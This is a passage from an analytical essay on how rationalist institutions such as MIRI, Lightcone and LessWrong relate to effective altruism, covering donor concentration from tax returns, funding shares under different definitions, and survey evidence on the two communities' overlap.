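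He also went beyond criticising individuals, writing in a later discussion that he had taken reasonable actions "aimed at getting the EA community to shut down or disappear", and would probably continue. He thought reform would be better but no longer expected it. When someone asked whether he meant to include the parts of the movement that work on poverty and animal welfare, he replied that they mostly had the same leaders. He believed their effect on the long-term future was small either way, and complained that people answered criticism of the movement's record on AI by pointing to malaria nets.

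The questioner disputed the point about shared leaders because Effective Ventures had begun to turn its projects into separate organisations. Funding was still largely shared, but sharing a donor is a weaker reason to close a malaria charity than sharing a chief executive. Habryka's case for winding down the movement is therefore much more persuasive for its AI work than for the rest.

Other users thought Habryka wasn't living up to his own standards, because he had often written about the harm effective altruism did through FTX but hadn't returned FTX's money. Habryka called "my lawyer told me so" a bad excuse for immoral behaviour in general, but said he didn't feel very guilty about how he had dealt with the FTX estate.

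The movement has not wound down, and Habryka, with his role at the Long-Term Future Fund, has not entirely left it.

### Manifest and the Guardian

Manifest is an annual forecasting conference organised by people from Manifold, a prediction market company. Lighthaven hosted it in June 2024. On 16 June the *Guardian* reported that events at Lighthaven had given a platform to people linked to scientific racism. It also covered the FTX estate's lawsuit, which led EA Forum users to question Habryka about the money.

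Critics thought inviting such people made their views more respectable and drove others away. Defenders argued that the speakers had come to talk about other subjects and that attendees could judge for themselves, much as Habryka argued to Moskovitz. One critic later wrote that many attendees held extreme racist views but gave no count, and it is hard to know how well the description fits a conference with hundreds of guests.

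The *Guardian* article can't have caused Good Ventures to withdraw from rationalist community building, because Berger had announced the withdrawal two days earlier. The conference had taken place the weekend before the announcement, which is also very late to have influenced such a large decision. It may have affected how Moskovitz explained the decision in the comments.

Lightcone did not change its policy, and Manifest has remained a regular event at Lighthaven. Effective altruists as well as rationalists attended or defended it. Forecasting interests both groups, so a boycott would have divided effective altruists too.

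### The 2025 debate on distance

In April 2025, EA Forum users debated whether effective altruism should distance itself from the rationalists. One user tried to distinguish the community centred on Berkeley from the general habit of reasoning carefully from evidence. The user argued that effective altruists could keep their distance from the community and still use many of its ideas, such as Bayesian reasoning (adjusting the strength of a belief as evidence comes in).

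Another user thought this gave the rationalists too much credit. People had valued reason for centuries before LessWrong, the user argued, so effective altruism could cut ties with the community without losing anything important. They considered the name "rationalist" arrogant, comparing it to a group calling itself "the intelligence movement", and argued that the community's influence made effective altruists less rational. They thought it was good news for effective altruism if Moskovitz was finished with the rationalists.

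Rejecting a name is easier than separating the groups. Users held the debate on software that Habryka's team had written, and many people working on AI safety belong to both communities. Effective altruists also have no central authority that could make them act together. For example, Good Ventures had withdrawn, but the EA Infrastructure Fund still gave Lightcone a grant a few months after the debate.

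## Measuring how concentrated the donors are

No public record lists all of MIRI's or Lightcone's donors, but tax returns, grant databases and the charities' own announcements together allow fairly good estimates. In several years one donor, not always the same one, supplied about 60% of MIRI's gifts. Lightcone depended almost entirely on three funders in 2022 and had a much wider base by 2025. The share of the money that counts as EA money depends heavily on the definition, and for MIRI's latest gifts it ranges from 0% to 71%.

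### What the tax returns show

Most sizeable US charities file a public Form 990 every year, which gives their revenue, spending and net assets. Two of its attachments deal with donors.

Schedule B lists large donors, normally those who gave at least $5,000, but the public rarely sees the names. Lightcone's return for 2024, as shown on Siviq, a website that republishes charities' tax data, has the word "RESTRICTED" in place of every donor's name, address and amount.

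Schedule A gives a public-support percentage, which helps to separate public charities from private foundations. MIRI calculated its percentage for 2024 in four steps:

1. It added up five years of gifts, leaving out any "unusual grants", and got $16.33 million.
2. It added $1.74 million of investment income, for total support of $18.07 million.
3. It took 2% of total support, about $361,000, as the most that one donor could count for, and subtracted everything above that. This removed $4.38 million.
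4. It divided the remaining $11.95 million by total support, which gives 66.13%.

A charity needs a public support percentage of one third to pass the main test. Each return gives the percentage for the current year and the previous one, so MIRI's 2024 return and CFAR's 2022 *Form 990* each cover two years.

| Charity | Five years ending | Gifts counted | Amount above the 2% cap | Public support |
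|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFAR | 2021 | Unknown | Unknown | 88.54% |
| CFAR | 2022 | $22.2 million | $4.9 million | 75.94% |
| MIRI | 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | 74.27% |
| MIRI | 2024 | $16.3 million | $4.4 million | 66.13% |

Lightcone has no percentage for 2024 because it was in its first five years as a charity. It also qualifies under a different rule, which excludes all money from insiders and major contributors and would put its percentage at about 90%. But the $158,765 it reports receiving from such people is exactly what it paid that year to a related company, Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, so the tax return may contain a mistake.

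### Why 66% is misleading

Small donors gave far less than two thirds of MIRI's money. MIRI's percentage can suggest otherwise mainly because it leaves out "unusual grants". ProPublica shows $25.77 million in gifts to MIRI in 2021, but Schedule A counts only $5.31 million for that year. The $20.46 million difference is close to the $19.97 million total of that year's two big cryptocurrency gifts, so MIRI probably left both out, including the largest gift it has ever received. The rules allow this so that a charity doesn't lose its status because of one unexpected windfall.

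If MIRI had included the $20.46 million, total support would have been $38.5 million and the cap about $771,000. Its public support would have been roughly 35% to 40%, barely enough to pass. The range is wide because the return doesn't show how many other donors were over the cap.

The cap also doesn't apply to gifts from other publicly supported charities. A rich donor can put money into an account at a community foundation and recommend a grant from it, and the whole grant then counts as public support. This probably happened with some of Open Philanthropy's money. Good Ventures lists its 2020 grant to MIRI as $6.24 million. If the cap had applied to all of it, MIRI would have had to subtract about $5.9 million for this grant alone, more than the $4.38 million it subtracted for all its donors over five years.

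CFAR's figures suggest the same thing. FTX and Open Philanthropy awarded Lightcone about $8.5 million in 2022, when CFAR was still its legal home, but CFAR subtracted only $4.9 million for all donors combined from 2018 to 2022.

Even when a charity's tax returns omit donors' names, they show how much money the charity can't spend freely, which gives some indication of those donors' power. According to Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research*, restricted funds made up $13.97 million of MIRI's $29.6 million in net assets at the start of 2022. They fell by $2.39 million during the year, which is consistent with the $2.5 million a year that the anonymous cryptocurrency investor allowed MIRI to spend.

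### CFAR's returns and Lightcone's money

CFAR's revenue is a very misleading measure of its workshops. The table gives total revenue in millions of dollars.

| Year | MIRI | CFAR, including Lightcone's projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.72 | 0.56 |
| 2014 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| 2015 | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| 2016 | 2.36 | 1.98 |
| 2017 | 5.94 | 2.11 |
| 2018 | 5.71 | 3.86 |
| 2019 | 4.76 | 1.57 |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 2.32 |
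| 2021 | 25.56 | 4.53 |
| 2022 | 1.91 | 11.65 |
| 2023 | 1.86 | 9.09 |
| 2024 | 1.53 | 6.33 |

CFAR's best years for revenue came after it had mostly stopped running workshops. According to Siviq's breakdown of CFAR's 2024 programme spending, $8.66 million (89%) went to Lightcone's projects and $1.05 million to CFAR's own workshops and research. CFAR's return also includes Lighthaven's $2.22 million in rent and $20.8 million mortgage.

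Lightcone Infrastructure Inc., the new charity, reported revenue of $1.58 million on its own 2024 return. Adding this to CFAR's $6.33 million counts some money twice. For example, CFAR still employed most of Lightcone's staff and billed the new charity for their time, so a donation to Lightcone could appear as a gift on one return and as a reimbursement on the other. Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. spent $818,217 that year, so the overlap is probably at most that amount, or about a tenth of the combined revenue.

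The returns also record Lightcone's repayment of donations as an expense. CFAR reported $1.92 million in legal settlement costs in 2024, presumably mostly for the FTX case. Its 2022 return includes FTX's gifts in full, so FTX's share of that year's donations overstates its final contribution.

Grant databases can fill some of the gaps, because foundations have to name the organisations they fund. Cause IQ, one such database, lists two grants from Good Ventures to CFAR, one of $500,000 for Lightcone and another of $350,000. But the largest grant listed, $4,153,800, came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages accounts for many wealthy people. The listing doesn't show whose money it was, and gives the purpose as "Health".

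### Three measures

Suppose s₁ is the largest donor's share of a charity's income, s₂ is the second largest donor's share, and so on for all n donors. Three simple measures of concentration are:

- **Largest donor's share:** s₁
- **Top-three share:** s₁ + s₂ + s₃
- **Sum of squared shares:** H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The sum of the donors' squared shares is 1 if a single donor gives everything and close to 0 if thousands of people give similar amounts. Economists use the same formula, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (H), to judge whether a few companies dominate a market. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal-sized donors that would produce the same concentration.

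H is useful because, unlike the largest donor's share, it also depends on how the rest of the income is divided. Two charities might each get 40% of their income from one donor. If the first gets the rest from two donors, who provide 40% and 20% of its income, its H is 0.36. If the second gets the rest from thousands of small donors, its H is only about 0.16.

### MIRI's donors

MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser and the two gifts that followed make a good example because MIRI published all the main amounts. Of the $16.3 million, Moskovitz gave 61.3%, an anonymous donor 17.8%, SFF 9.8% and about 350 others 11.1%, or 0.03% each on average. The sum of squares is:

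0.613² + 0.178² + 0.098² + (350 × 0.0003²) ≈ 0.376 + 0.032 + 0.010 + 0.000 ≈ 0.42

The top three donors supplied 89% of MIRI's income, which was as concentrated as if it had come from 2.4 equal donors. MIRI counts all its anonymous small donors as one person, but this matters little, because H would rise only to 0.43 even if one person had given the small donors' entire 11%.

Before the two large gifts, the fundraiser was far less concentrated. SFF's match made up 47% of the money and H was about 0.22.

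A count of donors would not have shown this change. MIRI's donors on record rose 9%, from 4,488 in late 2024 to 4,872 by April 2026, while one man supplied most of the new money.

The next table extends the largest donor's share back to 2016. It divides the estimated yearly payments from Open Philanthropy, and the anonymous investor's gift, by the total gifts reported on MIRI's returns.

| Year | Total gifts | Largest donor | Share |
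|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.3 million | Open Philanthropy | 22% |
| 2017 | $5.8 million | Open Philanthropy | 21% |
| 2018 | $5.5 million | Open Philanthropy | 25% |
| 2019 | $4.5 million | Open Philanthropy | 62% |
| 2020 | $7.6 million | Open Philanthropy | 57% |
| 2021 | $25.8 million | Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | 61% |

The estimates assume that MIRI recorded Open Philanthropy's grants in instalments. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2026) describe counting a multi-year grant up front, but MIRI can't have counted the whole 2020 award of $7.70 million that way, because all its gifts that year totalled only $7.63 million. Instalments are the better guess, though the exact split is uncertain.

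In 2021 the top three donors gave about 94% of the money and H was 0.42, the same as for the latest gifts. MIRI has repeatedly relied on one donor for around 60% of its gifts, but the donor has changed from Open Philanthropy to a cryptocurrency investor and, most recently, to Moskovitz. This is riskier than having many donors but safer than depending on the same donor throughout.

MIRI's donors look much less concentrated over a longer period. MIRI received about $78 million in gifts from 2010 to early 2026, including SFF's match and the two recent gifts. The anonymous investor gave 21% of that, Open Philanthropy 20% and Moskovitz 13%, and H is about 0.11. But nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. If they and Open Philanthropy count as one donor, that donor's share is 33% and H rises to 0.16. Merging them makes sense for asking whose money funded MIRI, but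 less sense for asking who decided on the grants, since Open Philanthropy used a committee and Moskovitz probably chose his recent gift himself.

### Lightcone's donors

Lightcone's figures are less certain. Habryka's rough split of its 2022 funding into equal thirds from FTX, Open Philanthropy and SFF gives a largest share of 33%, a top-three share of 100% and an H of 0.33. Lighthaven didn't open for bookings until 2023, so including its revenue doesn't change the 2022 figures.

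CFAR's 2022 return provides a check on the equal thirds. It lists $11.15 million in gifts, including money for CFAR's own work. FTX's $4 million was 36% of the total, and Open Philanthropy's $4.5 million was 40% if CFAR recorded it all at once. H is then between 0.29 and 0.35, depending on how many donors gave the rest, so the 0.33 from equal thirds is about right.

By 2025 the picture had changed completely. Lightcone Infrastructure received about $3.1 million in donations and $3.2 million in revenue from Lighthaven. The donations break down roughly as follows:

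- About 600 people gave $2 million, or 65%.
- SFF's recommendation brought in at most $655,000, or 21%, after Tallinn kept half to recover his advance.
- The remaining $445,000 or so, about 14%, came from the EA Infrastructure Fund and any other donors.

Lightcone hasn't published the size of each gift, so the calculation assumes that no individual gave more than $100,000, the size of the largest individual gifts that donors have mentioned in public. An unknown gift of $500,000 would raise the H calculated from donations alone by nearly 0.03.

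| Lightcone's income | Largest share | Top-three share | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 33% | About 100% | 0.33 |
| 2025, donations only | 21% | At most 39% | 0.05–0.09 |
| 2025, with Lighthaven's revenue | 19% | At most 37% | 0.05–0.06 |

Including Lighthaven's revenue lowers the concentration only slightly, because it adds one very large customer, MATS. In 2025, MATS was Lightcone's biggest source of income, ahead of SFF.

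The donations-only figures may also understate Tallinn's role. He kept half of SFF's recommendation, which reduced Lightcone's debt to him instead of giving it cash. Counting that half as a gift would raise his share of donations to about 35%. None of these figures include his mortgage loan to Lightcone, because a loan isn't income.

Lightcone's funding in 2025 was as spread out as if it had come from 11 to 20 equal donors, compared with three in 2022, but Lightcone was much closer to closing in 2025. H falls when a charity gains small donors or loses its biggest funders. Both happened to Lightcone, and small donors replaced only part of the money it had lost. MIRI's funding was more concentrated, with an H of 0.42 in early 2026, but it had enough money for about three years.

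### Which donors count as effective altruists

Concentration figures need no opinion about anyone's beliefs, but an estimate of EA's share does. Three rules cover most of the reasonable positions.

The narrow rule counts funders that call themselves effective altruist, such as the EA Infrastructure Fund. It also counts the Long-Term Future Fund, which belongs to the same family of funds, and FTX, because of its close ties to the movement.

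The middle rule adds Moskovitz and Tuna, whether they gave directly, through Good Ventures or on Open Philanthropy's advice. The broad rule also adds Tallinn and SFF. All three rules leave out small donors, whose views nobody has recorded.

| Income | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, December 2025 fundraiser and early 2026 gifts | 0% | 61% | 71% |
| MIRI, 2010 to early 2026 | Under 1% | 33% | About 37% |
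| Lightcone, 2022 | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Lightcone, 2025, donations only | Up to 14% | Up to 14% | Up to 35% |
| Lightcone, 2025, with Lighthaven's revenue | Up to 7% | Up to 7% | Up to 17% |

Counting Moskovitz as an EA donor raises EA's share of MIRI's latest funding from zero to 61%, while adding Tallinn and SFF makes a much smaller difference. For Lightcone in 2025, the middle rule adds nothing because Good Ventures had stopped giving, and Tallinn accounts for most of the money counted under the broad rule.

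The narrow rule is too strict to be very useful. A committee named for effective altruism decided Open Philanthropy's last two general grants to MIRI, and Good Ventures listed some of Lightcone's money under growing the EA community. The rule counts those grants as unconnected to EA, so it mostly measures what funders call themselves. Adding Open Philanthropy to the narrow group would raise MIRI's long-run figure from under 1% to about 20%.

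The broad rule has the opposite problem: it counts too much money as EA money. Tallinn supported MIRI before the movement had a name, and Lightcone after Good Ventures had withdrawn. If his donations count as EA money because he shares the movement's concern about AI, then so do those of nearly everyone who gives to MIRI for that reason, and MIRI would be dependent on EA by definition.

The middle rule is therefore the most defensible. It works well for 2016 to 2021, when Moskovitz's money reached MIRI through Open Philanthropy's staff and committees. It is more doubtful for the $10 million in 2026, which he seems to have given without Open Philanthropy's involvement. Someone who cares more about EA institutions than about EA-inspired fortunes could reasonably exclude that gift, which would bring EA's share of MIRI's latest money back to zero.

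Donors whose views are unknown could still change the results considerably. If the anonymous cryptocurrency investor were a committed effective altruist, MIRI's middle figure for 2010 to early 2026 would rise from 33% to 54%.

The main uncertainty for Lightcone is how much of the money from its 600 or so individual donors came from effective altruists. If half of it did, EA's share of the 2025 donations under the middle rule would rise from at most 14% to as much as 47%.

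Some of Lighthaven's customers pay with grants, which raises a similar problem. If about half of the venue's revenue came from organisations that relied on EA funders, and all of that counted as EA money, the middle figure for EA's share of Lightcone's total 2025 income would rise from at most 7% to about a third. That is probably too high, since those organisations also had other income and got the use of a building in return.

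## Whether the rationalist institutions form a separate lineage

Donor lists alone can't settle which movement MIRI belongs to, because EA supplied either none or most of MIRI's latest funding, depending on whether Moskovitz counts as an effective altruist. MIRI's history may help. If the rationalist institutions got their founders, ideas and members from outside EA, they form a separate lineage and are more accurately called EA's allies than its offshoots.

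### The cases compared

The table lists the four kinds of tie in each period and what happened when a major funder left. The Alignment Forum is part of LessWrong, so the Lightcone rows cover it too.

| Institution and period | Money | Control | People | Origin | Exit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2000–2002 | Brian and Sabine Atkins | The Atkinses sat on the board | EA did not exist yet | Transhumanist mailing lists | The Atkinses stopped giving; MIRI survived on very little |
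| MIRI, 2003–2015 | Thiel, later also Tallinn, Evans and McCaleb | Some donors sat on the board | Some shared supporters from about 2010 | As above | Thiel stopped in 2015; MIRI survived |
| MIRI, 2016–2021 | Open Philanthropy (about 60% in some years) and cryptocurrency donors | No EA control | Former MIRI associates worked at Open Philanthropy | As above | Open Philanthropy's last grant ended in early 2022; MIRI lived on cryptocurrency gifts |
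| MIRI, 2022–2025 | Reserves, mostly from 2021 | One donor limited how fast MIRI could spend a gift | Its former director worked at Open Philanthropy | As above | Not tested |
| MIRI, 2026 | Moskovitz (61% of the latest money) | No known conditions | Soares evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons, which Moskovitz planned to use | As above | Not tested |
| LessWrong, 2009–2017 | Mostly unknown | MIRI owned the domain | Many users were effective altruists | Yudkowsky's essays | Lost its main writers, not a known funder; nearly died |
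| Lightcone's team, 2017–2024 | FTX, Open Philanthropy and SFF (about a third each in 2022) | CFAR was its legal home; Tallinn's company held the mortgage from 2022 | Habryka had worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism | The revival of LessWrong | Lost FTX, then Open Philanthropy; cut its budget by more than half and nearly closed |
| Lightcone, 2025–2026 | Lighthaven's customers, individual donors and SFF | Tallinn's company still holds the mortgage | Habryka helps to manage an EA fund | As above | Its largest customer planned to move a programme elsewhere; too early to judge |

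There is no sign that an EA organisation could appoint the institutions' directors in any of these periods. Funding tied the institutions to EA much more closely than governance did. Before 2025 they usually relied on a few large donors at a time, but no institution closed when a donor left.

MIRI was much luckier than Lightcone in the timing of its funding. It received its two big cryptocurrency gifts in 2021, while Open Philanthropy was still funding it, so it had the replacement money before it needed it. Lightcone lost FTX's funding first and was still dealing with the consequences when Open Philanthropy withdrew.

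MIRI can also shrink more easily than Lightcone. It could go back to being a few people who write and do research, as it was for most of its first decade, while Lightcone owes interest on a $20 million mortgage no matter how few people it employs.

### The argument for a separate lineage

The case for a separate lineage rests mainly on MIRI and has four premises:

1. The Singularity Institute existed before EA.
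2. Its first donors were not effective altruists.
3. Its community recruits people through its own writing.
4. It survived the loss of its largest EA funder.

MIRI is seven years older than GiveWell, but the other institutions have less claim to predate effective altruism (EA). LessWrong is older than EA's name but younger than GiveWell. Habryka's team opened the Alignment Forum and took the name Lightcone well after EA had become a movement, so Lightcone can claim the earlier origin only as the successor to LessWrong.

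**MIRI's first donors were not effective altruists.** There is good evidence for this up to about 2010, but the separation did not last long. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, found 813 people who said they could "however loosely" be described as effective altruists. Of these, 77 had given to MIRI, making it the fourth most popular charity in the survey. The Against Malaria Foundation came first, with 211 donors.

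These 77 people probably didn't give MIRI much of its money. The median respondent gave $450 to all charities in 2013. If the 77 were typical and gave all their donations to MIRI, they would have supplied about $35,000, or 2% of its revenue that year. A few rich donors among them could have made the figure much higher. Some may also have supported MIRI for years before they started calling themselves effective altruists, in which case EA didn't bring them to MIRI.

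The premise that the community recruits through its own writing is the best supported. In an unofficial survey of LessWrong users at the end of 2024, 22% said they had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and 17% through Scott Alexander's blog, now called Astral Codex Ten. Another 8% had been in the community since it was based on Overcoming Bias. Only 5% had come from an EA site. Among the newest members, 19% still named the Harry Potter story, which Yudkowsky had finished about ten years earlier, and 7% named an EA site. The survey had only 279 respondents, but a larger one the year before gave similar results.

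The rationalist community finds its own readers, but it has relied on EA funders to help turn them into researchers and writers. Lightcone Infrastructure says that popular posts and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* attract readers, some of whom eventually write posts that attract more. It says that becoming an active contributor usually takes three or four years of meeting people and talking through the ideas in person. EA money has paid for much of this in-person stage, including part of Lightcone's offices and many of the programmes at Lighthaven.

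MIRI and Lightcone both survived losing their largest EA funders. This is evidence of a separate lineage only if the replacement money came from outside the movement, and it isn't publicly known whether MIRI's anonymous cryptocurrency investor is an effective altruist. Moskovitz has since become MIRI's largest recent donor, so MIRI's separation from his fortune lasted about four years.

The 2024 survey gives some idea of who replaced Lightcone's EA funders. About 26% of LessWrong users considered themselves members of the EA community, and another 31% answered "sorta". If Lightcone's roughly 600 individual donors resembled the survey respondents, and effective altruists gave as much on average as the rest, EA's share of Lightcone's 2025 donations could be as high as 31%, or as high as 51% with the "sorta" group included. Many of Lightcone's new donors probably belong to both communities.

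The argument is therefore strong on the origins of MIRI and LessWrong and on how readers come to LessWrong. It is much weaker on funding, and it covers Lightcone only if Lightcone counts as a continuation of LessWrong.

Lightcone's description of itself fits the idea of a separate lineage. In its 2024 appeal, it called itself the main provider of infrastructure for "the rationality and AI safety communities", with no mention of EA. But a few years earlier it had also opened its offices to effective altruists, so the omission may be partly a result of its later quarrel with the movement.

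### The argument that the movements grew up together

The opposing view is that rationalists and effective altruists have been so mixed from the beginning that it makes little sense to call them separate lineages. A line from the Astral Codex Ten archive, quoted on the index page *EA*, describes EA's start as "a sort of merger and cross-pollination" between people trying to save lives, for example by curing malaria, and transhumanists trying to protect the long-term future.

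LessWrong's 2013 survey found 468 effective altruists, about 29% of respondents. Hurford and colleagues cite an estimate by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours that there were between 1,000 and 2,000 effective altruists worldwide at about that time. These figures suggest that LessWrong users made up between a quarter and a half of the movement. Todd may have used a stricter definition, which would make the true proportion lower.

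In the 2014 survey, 31% of effective altruists said they had first heard of EA through LessWrong, about twice as many as had heard of it from friends. A later analysis puts the figure at 39%, apparently because it leaves out people who chose "other" or didn't answer. Both figures are probably too high, because the organisers posted the survey on LessWrong but not on the websites of GiveWell, 80,000 Hours or Giving What We Can. Of the 813 effective altruists, 288 reached the survey through LessWrong. Even if this doubled LessWrong's share, the site would still have introduced about as many of them to EA as friends did.

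The next table shows how the overlap has changed. The questions and answer options varied from year to year, so small differences mean little.

| Year | LessWrong respondents who identified as effective altruists | Effective altruists who first heard of EA through LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About 29% | No figure |
| 2014 | No figure | 31% |
| 2018 | No figure | 12% |
| 2019 | No figure | 10% |
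| 2023 | 28% | No figure |
| 2024 | 26% | Under 10% |

The proportion of LessWrong users who identify with EA has barely changed in a decade, but EA no longer needs LessWrong to find members. By 2024, 80,000 Hours was introducing 16% of effective altruists to the movement, up from 3% to 5% in the first surveys, and personal contacts introduced 18%. LessWrong may still have sent EA as many people as before, since a smaller share of a larger movement can be the same number of people.

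LessWrong has also remained more important to effective altruists than the table suggests. About a fifth of them still say it helped them get involved, compared with 44% in 2014. In the 2024 EA Survey, slightly more (25%) said the same of Astral Codex Ten.

That blog's readers seem only loosely attached to either movement. *ACX Survey Results 2025* covers nearly 6,000 of them. About 12% identified as effective altruists, and another 34% answered "sorta". For rationalists, the figures were 13% and 44%. The results don't show how many people chose both labels, but they suggest that committed effective altruists are about as common as committed rationalists among a leading rationalist writer's readers.

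LessWrong's users identify more strongly as rationalists than as effective altruists. When the 2023 survey asked them to rate how well labels fitted them from 1 to 7, "rationalist" averaged 5.4 and "effective altruist" 4.0. All these surveys rely on volunteers, and people who fill in a long questionnaire about a community are probably more attached to it than most of its readers are.

The opposing argument also points to money. FTX, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn all funded organisations on both sides.

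Shared donors are weaker evidence of a common origin than shared members are. The donors in this case mostly wanted to reduce the risk from AI, so their support shows a common cause more than a common origin. Someone could fund both MIRI and a university's AI safety laboratory for the same reason, and that would not show that the two grew out of one movement.

The surveys suggest that the rationalist and EA communities have overlapped since about 2011. But in every year with data, most LessWrong users have not fully identified with EA.

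### People who moved between the movements

Habryka's career is the clearest example of someone bringing EA experience to a rationalist institution. He ran the first EA Global conference, then led the team that turned it into an annual series with thousands of attendees. He says he designed Lighthaven, Lightcone's most valuable asset, around what he learned from them. EA therefore partly shaped Lighthaven, even though the movement's largest donors no longer fund Lightcone.

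The exchange continued after he left. By late 2024 Habryka had spent 10% to 20% of his time for about five years on the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, which adds up to six months to a year of full-time work. His role kept Lightcone from applying for grants from the fund, although he was confident the fund would have judged an application quite favourably.

Other people moved towards EA, including Muehlhauser and Daniel Dewey, who both had ties to MIRI before they worked for Open Philanthropy. MIRI did not do well in the 2016 review, which suggests that such ties had not made the funder easy to persuade.

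These careers show that the two movements trust each other's people enough to hire them, but not that either movement controls the other's institutions. Habryka became one of EA's harshest critics while he was still helping to give away its money.

### Whether rationalists mainly influenced effective altruism

On a third reading, the rationalist institutions are separate because they are more like one of the sources of EA than a part of it. LessWrong supplied many of EA's early members, and MIRI helped interest EA's largest funder in AI.

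The 2014 survey fits this reading. About 41% of effective altruists supported work on the risks of AI two years before Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, and those who came from LessWrong were more likely to support work on existential risk. Later EA Surveys suggest that about 60% of the effective altruists who prioritise the long-term future had previously favoured another cause. Many of them must have changed their minds after joining, though not necessarily because rationalists persuaded them.

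Rationalist writing also brought people into AI safety directly. John Wentworth, an independent researcher based at Lighthaven who occasionally talked with newcomers to alignment, said he would not be surprised if most of those who arrived between April 2022 and April 2023 had come mainly because of one bleak post by Yudkowsky. This is a sympathetic observer's impression, but it describes a route into the field that doesn't go through EA.

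However, EA also has origins outside the rationalist community. In the 2024 EA Survey, among people who had discovered the movement through a book, article or blog post, 35% named Peter Singer as its author, 19% MacAskill, 4% Yudkowsky and 3% Alexander. These figures understate the last two, because LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten were separate options. Still, Singer's argument that people in rich countries should do much more for the poor did not come from LessWrong, and in 2014 poverty was the cause that most effective altruists supported (71%).

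The two movements' influence on outsiders is also hard to separate. Lightcone Infrastructure quotes Matt Clifford, who chaired the British research agency ARIA, on his meetings in China about AI. Clifford said he was struck that people there sorted the risks much as a post on LessWrong or the EA Forum would, but he didn't know how much of the similarity was due to the two sites' influence.

The third reading probably holds for AI but not for EA as a whole. Rationalists gave EA many of its first members and much of its early concern about AI, but its commitment to giving and its work on poverty came largely from elsewhere. In return, the rationalist institutions received money, including about $23 million from Open Philanthropy to MIRI and Lightcone's team.

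### Why origin doesn't determine independence

An institution can predate a movement and shape its ideas, yet still depend on it for money that the movement could withdraw. MIRI was in much the same position in 2020, when it was counting on Open Philanthropy for most of its budget.

An organization can also start within another and later become independent of it. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell but no longer depended on it after they separated. Lightcone is a less clear example. Its leader came from EA, and EA funders paid for much of its growth, but by 2025 most of its income came from Lighthaven's customers and individual donors. At least in direct funding, Lightcone in 2025 was more independent of EA than MIRI was in 2020, although their origins alone would suggest the opposite.

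A separate origin can still make independence easier, because an institution that recruited its own supporters can ask them for money when a funder leaves. When Lightcone appealed to LessWrong's readers in late 2024, they gave far more than most websites could expect to raise from their users, but Lightcone still needed grants from SFF and an EA fund.
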